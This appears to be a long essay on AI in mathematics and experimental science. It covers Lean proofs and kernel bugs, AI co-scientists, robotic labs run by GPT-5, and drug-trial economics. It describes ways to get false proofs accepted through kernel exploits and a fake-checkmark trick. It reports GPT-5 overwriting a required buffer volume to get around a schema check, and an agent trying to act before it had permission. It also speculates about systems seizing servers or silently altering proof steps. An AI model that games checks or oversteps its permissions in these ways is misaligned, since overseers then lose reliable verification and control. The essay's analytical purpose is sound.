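The Riemann hypothesis had the best protection available, a short statement that other people wrote before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the statement. In words, the statement is that if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, while a function in Lean has to return one.

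Alpöge's release included its own statements about Dirichlet L-functions, which had no such history. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests them by deleting one clause at a time to see which cases that clause excludes. In two of the statements, a strict inequality excludes zeros whose real part is 0, and writing "at least" instead would have made the statements false. *The Footprint Moved*, from the same website, audits 26 of the site's Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

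### Extra axioms and skipped checks

Anyone can get Lean to accept a one-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis by first adding the hypothesis as an axiom. A subtler method is to leave a gap marked "sorry", Lean's placeholder for unfinished work. Amateurs sometimes publish proofs like this, perhaps in good faith. In the *Zulip Chat Archive*, a record of Lean users' discussions, one author conceded that they had rushed out the first version of a Riemann "formalisation" and treated it more like a sketch. They said the rebuilt version they had since posted contained no axioms or placeholders.

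The axiom list exposes both tricks, as it did in the two of Sonny's files that used them. Another of the seven files skipped the kernel and still built successfully. A replay guards against this by feeding every declaration through the kernel again in a separate run. Sutherland and Rubinstein each replayed all 175,187 files of the long Riemann proof.

An axiom list needs some interpretation. *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line theorem about even numbers whose list gained the axiom of choice between two Lean releases. The theorem had not changed, but the new release found a different proof of a minor fact needed for the proof.

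### Faults in the checker

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. A search that selects whatever the kernel accepts will also select a false proof if it finds one that exploits a bug. That would be a novel means, though a small one, much like the distant tic-tac-toe move that won by crashing the opposing programs.

Something close to this happened in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. De Moura traces the error to how Lean's kernel handled certain nested definitions. The kernel built a simplified copy of each one, leaving out any parameter that the definition did not use. It then never checked that parameter, so somebody could put nonsense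 in it and derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved, including that the Collatz conjecture is false.

Nanoda also accepted the disproof. It did check the parameter, but an unrelated bug let this kind of nonsense through. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, but Kumar had used an old copy. He believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report on nanoda. The Lean developers posted a fix within an hour of hearing about the Lean bug.

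Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the blog Machine Logic, he compares them to a spare car that people tow everywhere in case of a breakdown, only for it to break down too. He knew of no case in which such a checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. That was a fair challenge on July 30, but two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI model specialising in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught every one. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from a proof that someone was relying on, but they do show that an independent checker can catch errors the kernel misses.

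Faults elsewhere in Lean can also mislead people. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) exploited an error in how Lean split strings to make it display blue checkmarks beside a nonsensical proof. The error affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the long Riemann proof. Checkmarks on a screen would therefore have been poor evidence for that proof, and the checks that separately written kernels ran on an export were much better.

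Since October Lean has also shipped with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, provided that set theory is. Claude wrote both the checker and this proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes that faults might remain in the compiler that builds con-leche, so Breitner also had AI translate con-leche into another language, Rust. Claude also wrote the Riemann proof, which con-leche checked. But Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote, accepted the Riemann proof too. Deliberately getting a false proof accepted would therefore have required faults in all three programs.

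In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. The concern that agents might do so unprompted is still reasonable, because models have become very good at finding these bugs and their proofs are now too long for anyone to read.

### What people read instead of the proof

Most mathematicians will never open the Lean files and will instead read explanations, which the kernel does not check. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. It shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates a written argument into Lean succeeds if the result compiles, so it may replace a faulty step with a different one that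 works, without flagging the change. The Lean proof then establishes the theorem, even though the written argument may still be wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any computational problem, because a translator has to resolve ambiguities in ordinary language. This makes it unlikely that software will ever take over translation completely. The result concerns all possible texts, though, so it doesn't prevent an expert from settling what a particular page means.

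The explanation of the Riemann proof is at an early stage. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. Its second version reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions stated in classical terms and proves none of them outright. Rubinstein lists these gaps, as an honest explanation should. An AI system might gloss over them, particularly if its developers had trained it on readers' ratings of how clear an explanation seemed. Its output would then be the mixed case, an answer selected partly by its effect on people, even though the proof behind it was sound.

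### What the system does while it searches

A Lean file is a program that can run other programs while it compiles. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines written by a model, he first put the files in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete everything on his machine. A malicious file could also tamper with the checking. De Moura points out that an attacker can write compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, which is why the kernel should run in a separate process. For this reason, the Riemann checks used an export that contains the steps of the proof but no executable code.

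The export protects the people who check a proof, but it doesn't show how the system found it. If a system took over a university's servers for a month to get more computing power, the kernel would still accept the resulting proof, and rightly, since the theorem would be true. The confinement therefore applies only to the finished proof, and the search must be confined separately. This is fairly easy in mathematics. A proof search needs processors, memory and a copy of Mathlib, so people can run it on machines with no internet connection if they are willing to do without online papers and outside tools.

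### Where else this works

Mathematics is unusual because people can state exactly what they want, checking an answer by computer takes far less work than finding it, and neither the search nor the check requires an experiment. In an essay for Asterisk that predates these results, Adam Marblestone called mathematics a closed domain with a source of ground truth. He explained that a model can therefore learn from its own attempts, as AlphaGo did from its own games, but in a language far richer than Go.

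The closest case is verified software, where the statement to be proved describes how a program behaves. Amazon uses Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, which controls who may do what in its systems. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved its key properties in Isabelle. The proofs took about ten times as long as designing and writing the program, according to Langley, who expects language models to take over much of the proof work.

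Stating what a program should do is often harder than stating a theorem. If the only formal requirement for a sorting routine were that its output be in order, GenProg's empty list would pass here too. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Nobody has such a list for a whole application. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging site written entirely in Lean, with proofs for only a few properties and ordinary tests for the rest. A verified program also eventually runs, so it can still do harm in any respect its requirements left out.

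Even in mathematics, the kernel can't determine which theorems deserve attention. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) list criteria in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* for a system that makes discoveries on its own. It should propose definitions and theorems, prove the theorems, and pick out a few as particularly interesting. They want independent tests of that choice, including human evaluation. A system that learned to please the evaluators might make dull theorems sound important.

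Most of science has no equivalent of the kernel. To find out whether the iron-nickel compound speeds up the reaction, a person or a machine has to make a gram of it.

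## AI systems that propose and run experiments

Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that tests in biomedicine, unlike those in mathematics, are slow, expensive and only partly informative. A good drug can fail because the cells were unhealthy, and a useless one can pass by luck. Someone therefore has to choose which few hypotheses to test, run the tests and interpret the results. AI systems have begun to take over these jobs, and each one moves them from displaying answers toward acting in the world.

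### Hypotheses that people test

The AI co-scientist, which Google introduced in 2025, produces only text. A scientist describes a research goal, and a team of agents built on Google's language model Gemini searches the literature, drafts and criticises hypotheses, and compares them in simulated debates. Each debate raises or lowers a hypothesis's Elo rating, a score also used to rank chess players. The system therefore selects hypotheses by a language model's opinion of what they say, with no input from experiments.

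*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists picked five existing drugs from the system's top 30, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in dishes. The other 25 suggestions had no effect beyond taking up some of the oncologists' time. The most striking of the three was binimetinib, a melanoma drug that worked at very low concentrations. But doctors had already given it, with limited success, to leukaemia patients for whom other treatments had failed. The system's new suggestion was to use it earlier, in patients who had not yet had chemotherapy.

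The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three from the new list, and only one, KIRA6, had much effect. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while the non-leukaemic control cells needed 180 nanomolar. Two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, concentrations that would more than halve the growth of the control cells, so KIRA6 is a promising lead against only the first of these lines.

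A separate project looked for treatments for liver scarring. According to *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, two of the three types of drug that the co-scientist recommended significantly reduced scarring in organoids, which are small pieces of human liver tissue grown in a laboratory. One of the effective drugs, vorinostat, already has US approval as a cancer treatment.

In the third test, a group of microbiologists had already discovered that certain pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic-resistance genes, spread among many species of bacteria by using tails from different viruses that infect bacteria. Before the finding was public, the group asked the co-scientist how the DNA spreads so widely, and within two days its top-ranked hypothesis matched theirs. The hypothesis would have been new to almost any biologist, but it wasn't a novel answer in the sense used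 here because the people overseeing the system already knew it. That also made it a good test, since they could check the system's answer.

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, does more of the work. It proposes experiments and analyses the data, but people do all the lab work. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes its search for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. After a literature review, Robin suggested increasing phagocytosis, the process by which cells swallow material, in a layer of cells in the eye. The researchers tested ten of its candidate drugs, and Robin's analysis picked out Y-27632. Robin then proposed measuring which genes this drug switched on, and the resulting data pointed to a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. A second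 list of candidates included ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, which outperformed Y-27632 in the phagocytosis test.

How much ripasudil helped is less clear. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) report that it increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold according to Robin's analysis and 1.75-fold according to a human one. That difference could easily decide whether a company thinks the drug is worth a trial.

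The idea was new, although not shockingly so. FutureHouse knew of no one who had proposed this class of drugs for the dry form of the disease. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the team said it was not yet a "move-37" moment. Some people online called the idea obvious in retrospect, which is consistent with Lehman and colleagues' warning about hindsight.

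*Nature* published papers on both systems in May 2026. By then Robin's developers had confirmed results in cells taken directly from human eyes. Robin had also proposed a different way to boost phagocytosis, by altering the cells' daily rhythm with KL001, an experimental drug that has never been given to a person. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the two papers, says the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, which usually take years.

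### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced a system that ran most of the experimental cycle without people. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed batches of experiments, robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory ran them, and software returned the measurements to GPT-5, which designed the next batch.

The aim was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which produces proteins without living cells. The method mixes DNA that encodes the protein with lysate (the contents of burst bacteria), salts, sugars, amino acids and other ingredients. Dozens of possible ingredients interact, so a good recipe is hard to work out by reasoning alone. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield by its brightness.

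Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The robots worked with plastic plates of 384 tiny wells. Each plate held four replicates of 78 mixtures, along with controls. GPT-5 designed the first round without any example recipes or results, relying on what it had learned in training. Early in the laboratory notebook it kept, GPT-5 recorded that yields from identical mixtures varied by more than 40%. The staff then diluted some stock solutions and reformulated others so the robots could dispense them more evenly. People also made changes in most of the other rounds.

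| Round | Plates | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Adjusted stock solutions that the robots dispensed unevenly |
| 2 | 32 | Nothing major; GPT-5 now had results to work from |
| 3 | 64 | Bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Improved the lysate and DNA; gave GPT-5 a computer, web access, fuller data and a paper with the best published recipe |
| 5 | 62 | Nothing major |
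| 6 | 128 | Had GPT-5's reasoning graded against a rubric written by experts |

The lowest cost fell in every round. The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, from a 2025 preprint by Olsen and colleagues. Its yield was 27% higher, at 3.04 grams per litre instead of 2.39. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates overall, while Smith and colleagues count 29,527 mixtures and 480 plates in the six rounds.

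Nobody could have read that many recipes in advance, so software checked every design against a schema, a set of rules in code, before it reached the robots. The rules covered the plate layout, the placement of controls and the number of repeats, and they required that the laboratory have each ingredient in stock and be able to dispense the specified volume. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the team needed because some would fail. It could give the robots only recipes, and Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that told the machines what to do.

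Two faulty plates passed the schema's checks. In one, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in every well, so the wells made no protein. The plate passed because the schema mostly tested whether a design was physically possible. In the other, GPT-5 overwrote the required 2 microlitres of a basic buffer solution to make room for other ingredients within the 20-microlitre limit. The real wells then exceeded the limit, presumably because the robots added buffer to every well regardless. The team added a rule to prevent this. Smith and colleagues count both plates as design flaws, and neither did any harm. But the buffer change got around a constraint in a way the schema's writers had not anticipated, so it was a novel means on a very small scale.

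### What was new in the recipes

The 40% saving had several causes, and GPT-5 was responsible for only some of them. Olsen and colleagues' mixture cost $1,676 per litre, and the new one cost about $1,280, judging by its price per gram and its yield. The higher yield alone would have lowered the price to about $551 per gram, which accounts for roughly half of the saving. The other half came from the cheaper mixture. About five-sixths of the reduction in the mixture's cost came from using less lysate and DNA, by far the most expensive components. The laboratory's standard procedure put the same amount of lysate and DNA in every well, so GPT-5 did not choose to use less of them, but it did have to find recipes that would still give a high yield.

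It is also hard to say what produced the big improvement in round 4, because the better lysate and DNA, the computer, the web access, the extra data and Olsen and colleagues' paper were all introduced at once. Measuring how much each contributed would require a comparison in which GPT-5 got some of these and not others.

The recipes were modestly new. OpenAI describes them as low-cost combinations that people had not tested in this configuration. The cheapest contained more ribose than Olsen and colleagues' recipe and a fifth as much of one costly building block of RNA. It also used guanine in place of another such building block, a substitution Olsen and colleagues had already reported. GPT-5 deserves some credit because it had proposed ribose and several other ingredients of the published recipe before anyone showed it the paper.

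The experimental strategy was not new. People decided that GPT-5 should propose a batch, see the results and propose another, and they set the number of repeats and the method of measurement. Beyond the recipes, GPT-5 mainly contributed by suggesting more than 20 extra ingredients, and the staff decided which to buy.

It is uncertain how far the result extends. OpenAI cautions that it concerns one protein and one version of the method, and that people still had to improve protocols and handle ingredients. When the team used one of the recipes to make twelve other proteins, six reached a level visible in a standard test. Yield also depends on the size and shape of the container, probably because they affect how much oxygen gets in. The $422 recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the plates, barely more than the published recipe. Another recipe, at $430, made 0.72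 in the plates, so it may be better for robotic work.

### When the result needs interpreting

Robots were running their own experiments long before GPT-5. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the idea to Adam, a robot that King and his colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam chose experiments, carried them out and interpreted the results. Its successor, Eve, searched for drugs. According to *Genesis* (2024), a paper from the same group, Eve's most significant discovery was that triclosan, an ingredient of some toothpastes, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites.

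Eve is working on yeast again. In September, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) announced that King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden had added language models and automated reasoning to the robot. The system uses the yeast's genome, its metabolism and earlier studies to identify questions, then recommends experiments to answer them and evaluates the outcomes. Wik does not describe any particular discovery, so the announcement is better evidence of what the system can attempt than of what it has found. King says people remain essential for setting priorities and judging the wider significance of results.

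A-Lab shows why somebody may need to check the results as well. It is an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, California, that mixes and heats powders to make inorganic materials. In November 2023, according to the abstract on QxMD, its developers reported that it had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Other scientists then doubted that A-Lab had identified all the compounds correctly and that the compounds were novel.

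The first objection concerned X-ray diffraction, the method A-Lab used to identify what was in its powders. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are spaced, and software compares the resulting pattern with those of candidate structures. Different structures can produce very similar patterns, and a powder may contain more than one structure, so the software can misidentify the product even when the furnace works perfectly.

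Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded in *Author Correction* in January 2026, more than two years after the original paper. They dropped one compound because it had been included in the training data by mistake, and reanalysed the other 40 patterns by hand. They confirmed 36, but X-ray diffraction alone could not settle the remaining four. The 90% success rate is respectable for software, but establishing it took people, peer review and considerable time.

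They conceded more on novelty, explaining that "novel" had meant new to the platform that made the predictions, not necessarily new to science. Neither sense quite fits the question of what surprises people. The 58 targets came from earlier calculations, and the developers had the list before the experiments began, so the compounds were not novel answers, whether or not another chemist had made them first. Any surprise would have been in the choice of ingredients and temperatures.

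*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) argues that when a robotic laboratory meets its criteria for having made a material, the evidence supports the claim that it met those criteria. It doesn't automatically show that the material is new or useful, or explain how the process works. Similarly, a Lean file may not prove what its author says it proves, but anyone can check by reading the formal statement. With A-Lab, somebody had to re-examine the diffraction patterns because reading the software's conclusion would not have been enough.

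### Choosing an experiment is choosing an action

Adam's method can be written as a loop. The system assigns each hypothesis h a probability b(h), chooses an experiment a, observes an outcome y, and revises its probabilities using Bayes' rule:

b′(h) = P(y | h, a) b(h) / Σ_k P(y | k, a) b(k).

P(y | h, a) is the probability of seeing y after doing a if h is true, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses k. The next experiment starts from the revised probabilities b′.

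Suppose the chemists with the iron-nickel catalyst want to know whether it works because of the tin or because of its crystal structure, and consider the two equally likely. They could make the same structure without tin. They expect a fast reaction with probability 0.8 if the structure is responsible, and 0.1 if the tin is. If the reaction is fast, the probability that the structure is responsible rises from 0.5 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or about 0.89. Testing the original compound again would not change the probabilities, since both hypotheses predict the same result.

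A natural selection criterion for experiments is the expected reduction in uncertainty, minus the cost:

a* = argmax_a { entropy(b) − E[entropy(b′)] − cost(a) }.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of one bit. The tin-free experiment removes about 0.40 bits on average. If the hypotheses differed much more sharply at twice the pressure, with a fast reaction 98% likely under one and 2% likely under the other, an experiment at that pressure would remove about 0.86 bits. The system would therefore prefer it unless the cost term reflected that the reactor isn't rated for that pressure. Li's version of the criterion includes separate terms for risk and cost, but someone still has to quantify the risk.

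The formula has the same form as the one for choosing a policy, with information as the good outcome. A system that uses it selects experiments by their effects, whereas the co-scientist can rank hypotheses by their content. Zhu and Cai call the move from predicting an answer to selecting an intervention the most important conceptual step in the development of AI agents. In a laboratory, a novel answer can be hard to separate from a novel action, because isolating an unexpected cause often takes an unexpected experiment. For example, if a system's hypothesis is that traces of lubricant from a pump are speeding up the reaction, a natural test is to run the pump without lubricant.

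The information doesn't have to come from an experiment either, because a bit of information counts the same in the formula whatever its source. If the system has an email account, the cheapest way to learn what the tin does may be to write to a technician at a rival company.

King argues that science is an easier subject for AI than many others because the physical world does not try to deceive anyone, whereas people in business or politics may. Experiments can still be noisy and hard to understand, and a measurement may not mean what it appears to mean. Layzell, for example, found that his oscillators were picking up radio waves.

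A laboratory can also limit which experiments the system can choose. GPT-5 chose actions, but each action was a set of volumes of ingredients from a list, so it could surprise people only with the mixtures it chose. When people carry out the experiments, as they do for Robin, they can read each proposal first, but the laboratory then loses the advantage of robots that work through the night.

### An agent with limited permissions

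In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto let a language model interpret the data freely and choose what to measure next. But the model could use the instrument only by submitting requests, which ordinary software accepted or refused.

Before the work begins, the agent drafts a document setting limits on the work, based on the researcher's requirements. It specifies the goal, the measurement method, the number of measurements and the samples the agent may use. The researcher approves the document and separately switches on the agent's permission to act. After that, the agent needs no approval for individual measurements. The laboratory's server checks each request, and the computer that controls the instrument checks it again. Because these checks are outside the model, they work the same way whatever the model's training has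 rewarded.

The trial, published in November 2026, concerned a reaction that turns a simple chemical, p-toluidine, into an orange dye. Chemists prepared 28 wells, 24 to test six oxidants at four strengths each and four as controls. The agent had to find the well with the most dye, using an instrument that separates a sample's contents and weighs their molecules. A well can use up all its p-toluidine and still contain little dye, so the agent could not just pick the well that had used up the most.

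The agent's interpretations held up when checked. Potassium permanganate at the highest strength gave the most dye, and the best wells for the next three oxidants gave less than a tenth as much. A separate analysis with the instrument maker's software produced the same ranking. The agent identified the dye from its mass and other evidence, three chemists agreed, and a pure sample made for comparison confirmed the identification. The agent noticed that the signal in the weakest wells included an impurity, so it reported the amounts of dye there as upper limits. It also flagged two wells whose samples had apparently not reached the instrument. The agent didn't need permission for any of this, because a wrong interpretation would only have added a mistaken statement to a shared record that the chemists could check.

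The agent made 465 tool calls in the main workspace, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them. Most were stopped for routine reasons, such as a well already being in the queue or another session using the instrument. In one case, the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had switched on its permission to act. The software blocked the attempt, and the agent posted a request for the researcher to review. Later it worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from anyone, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

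The human researcher committed the clearest breach of procedure. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the maximum number of measurements from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend approved limits, so the change was made directly in the database, without the approval step. Liu and colleagues report this as a weakness in their design. It is a common one, since people tend to bypass safeguards that don't let them change their minds.

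Because the trial measured every well, it also couldn't show whether the agent made good choices when measurements were scarce. To test that, Liu and colleagues replaced the instrument with a simulator that returned the stored result for whichever well the agent picked. In 23 simulated runs, the agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. It found the best well in every run that allowed eight or more measurements, in two of three runs that allowed four, and in none that allowed one or two. With 28 measurements available, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at number 21. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that random choice is an easy standard to beat, and they did not compare the agent with the usual statistical methods for choosing experiments.

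The arrangement gives the laboratory roughly what the catalyst company wanted, an agent that can be inventive about chemistry but conventional about everything else. This was easier to achieve here than it would be in purchasing, because the agent mainly chose which of 28 wells to measure next and didn't prepare any of the samples. Liu and colleagues want the agent to also choose which reaction to prepare, which would give it many more ways to act unexpectedly.

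That would also make it more important to check whether the chemistry is safe, which the system does not yet do. The existing checks establish only whether a request uses an approved method and an approved well, and whether the instrument is free. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a second agent to assess the hazards before a researcher approves the limits. They have not yet tested the emergency stop during a real run.

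## How much value needs only novel answers

The catalyst company already has chemists, suppliers and a reactor. It lacks only a formula, so a system that does nothing but display formulas could give it almost everything it wants. To claim the same about great advances in general, one needs three premises:

1. The scarce input to a great advance is knowing what to do.
2. Once people know what to do, they can do it by familiar methods.
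3. People, or machines that behave predictably, can apply those methods.

If all three premises are true, novel answers are enough. Medicine is a good field to test the premises in because drug developers carefully record what happens to their ideas.

### Is knowledge the scarce input?

CRISPR, now a standard tool for editing genes, comes from the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology, argues from cases like this that hundreds of discoveries could be made by connecting facts already in the literature. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few researchers often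 make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.

CRISPR is a favourable example, though, because we know how it turned out. Bacteria do many strange things, and even a brilliant reader in 1990 might not have picked out the one that would matter.

Economic statistics also suggest a smaller role for research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025) examines US output per hour of work, which grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Private research and development (R&D) contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that and public research about as much, so R&D explains only about a fifth of the growth. Around half came from giving workers more machines and buildings, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

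This way of counting probably understates the value of research. When a haulage firm buys a second truck, the statistics record more capital, although somebody had to invent trucks first. They also record very little of what a cure is worth to a person who would have died without it. But even in a model Erdil and Barnett consider, where R&D drives all growth not due to extra capital and labour, raising R&D by 1% adds only half as much to output as raising labour by 1%.

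Some large benefits need no new knowledge. Oral rehydration salts, a cheap remedy for the fluid loss that can kill children with diarrhoea, have been in use for half a century. Many children who need them still don't get them, and a better formula would not help those children much.

### A ten-year drug programme

Even where knowledge is scarce, finding it may take up only a small part of the time a project takes. Suppose a company spends three years finding a drug candidate, five testing it and two setting up production. An AI system then learns to find candidates ten times as fast.

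| Case | Finding | Testing | Production | Total (years) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Finding ten times faster | 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 7.3 | 1.37 |
| Finding takes no time | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1.43 |
| Finding ten times faster, testing halved | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2 | 4.8 | 2.08 |

However good the system becomes at finding candidates, it cannot make the programme more than 1.43 times as fast by that route. The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering:

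speedup = 1 / (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + p₃/s₃).

Each p is a stage's share of the original time, and each s is how many times faster that stage becomes. For the second row this gives 1 / (0.3/10 + 0.5 + 0.2), or 1.37.

The limit can be even lower. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases of cancer drug trials. If the other stages stayed the same, finding candidates ten times as fast would make the whole programme only 1.21 times as fast.

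But these numbers describe how long things take now. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, which applies Amdahl's law to office work, points out that estimates of how much work must stay human come from studies of how people currently spend their time, not from measurements of the minimum human time the work requires. The minimum time for testing a drug may also be well below five years. Amodei notes that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and thinks about two months would arguably have been enough.

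### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

Human trials have three phases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients and takes one to four years. As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

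Rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, comes close to the invented programme. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from the target to a candidate took roughly 18 months. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a review, gives four to five years as typical and dates the start of phase 1 to 2021. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* reports that in a later trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had entered phase 3. AI saved about three years of searching, but testing in people has already taken about five years and may need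 several more.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* found that 80–90% of molecules from companies built around AI succeeded in phase 1, but only about 40% in phase 2. ProMarket puts the usual rates at about 50% in phase 1 and 40% in phase 2. The record is short, but if these rates held up, 100 ordinary candidates would leave 20 drugs ready for phase 3, and 100 AI-discovered ones would leave about 34. That would be a real gain, although it would come from avoiding failures in phase 1, the cheapest stage.

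*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the pattern to what each phase tests. Success in phase 1 depends mostly on the molecule, including how the body absorbs it and whether it does harm, while success in phase 2 depends on whether acting on the target helps patients. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules but not yet better than people at choosing targets, and knowledge of the right target is probably scarcer than knowledge of how to design a molecule.

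Both rates are uncertain. The phase 1 figure rests on 21 successes among 24 molecules, as *Redefining drug discovery* notes, and the phase 2 figure rests on fewer. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* also reports an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. However, BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* puts the current industry average for phase 2 at 29%, which would make 40% rather good by comparison.

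Having many more good candidates could also slow other stages. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares drug development to seven lanes of traffic feeding into one toll booth, where faster cars get through no sooner than slower ones. Ten times as many candidates would need far more patients, clinics and money for trials. People know how to run a phase 2 trial, but they can run only so many at once.

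### Better answers can shorten the tests

A more effective drug needs a smaller trial even if nobody changes how trials work, an advantage the toll booth comparison leaves out. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit.

Zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill, is the closest of the tracker's candidates to approval. Its designers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, so whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed. Its target was not new, since the existing drug Sotyktu blocks the same enzyme, TYK2. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that after 16 weeks zasocitinib had completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, compared with 14% on Sotyktu. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027.

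A rough formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the average of the two success rates and d is the difference between them. This gives a trial about a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 35% and 14%, n is about 67. If the difference were half as large, the trial would need roughly four times as many patients.

Yet Takeda's phase 3 results cover nearly 3,000 patients. One good reason for such large numbers is that rare harms are easy to miss in small groups. A side effect that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 patients, but only about a 13% chance among 134. A better drug can therefore shorten the test of whether it works more than the test of whether it is safe.

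### An AI that does all of a biologist's work

Amodei expects the gains he predicts to come from what he calls a "virtual biologist", an AI system that does the whole job, rather than from answers about existing data. It would plan experiments, carry them out and invent new ways to measure things. He guesses that such systems could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He doubts they could fit 100 years into one, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat some of them to learn what they need.

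For a drug that works very well, he thinks the delay could be about a year. If testing in the invented programme took one year and finding the candidate took 0.3 years, the total would be 3.3 years. Production would then be the longest stage, so speeding up the whole process matters more than perfecting one part of it.

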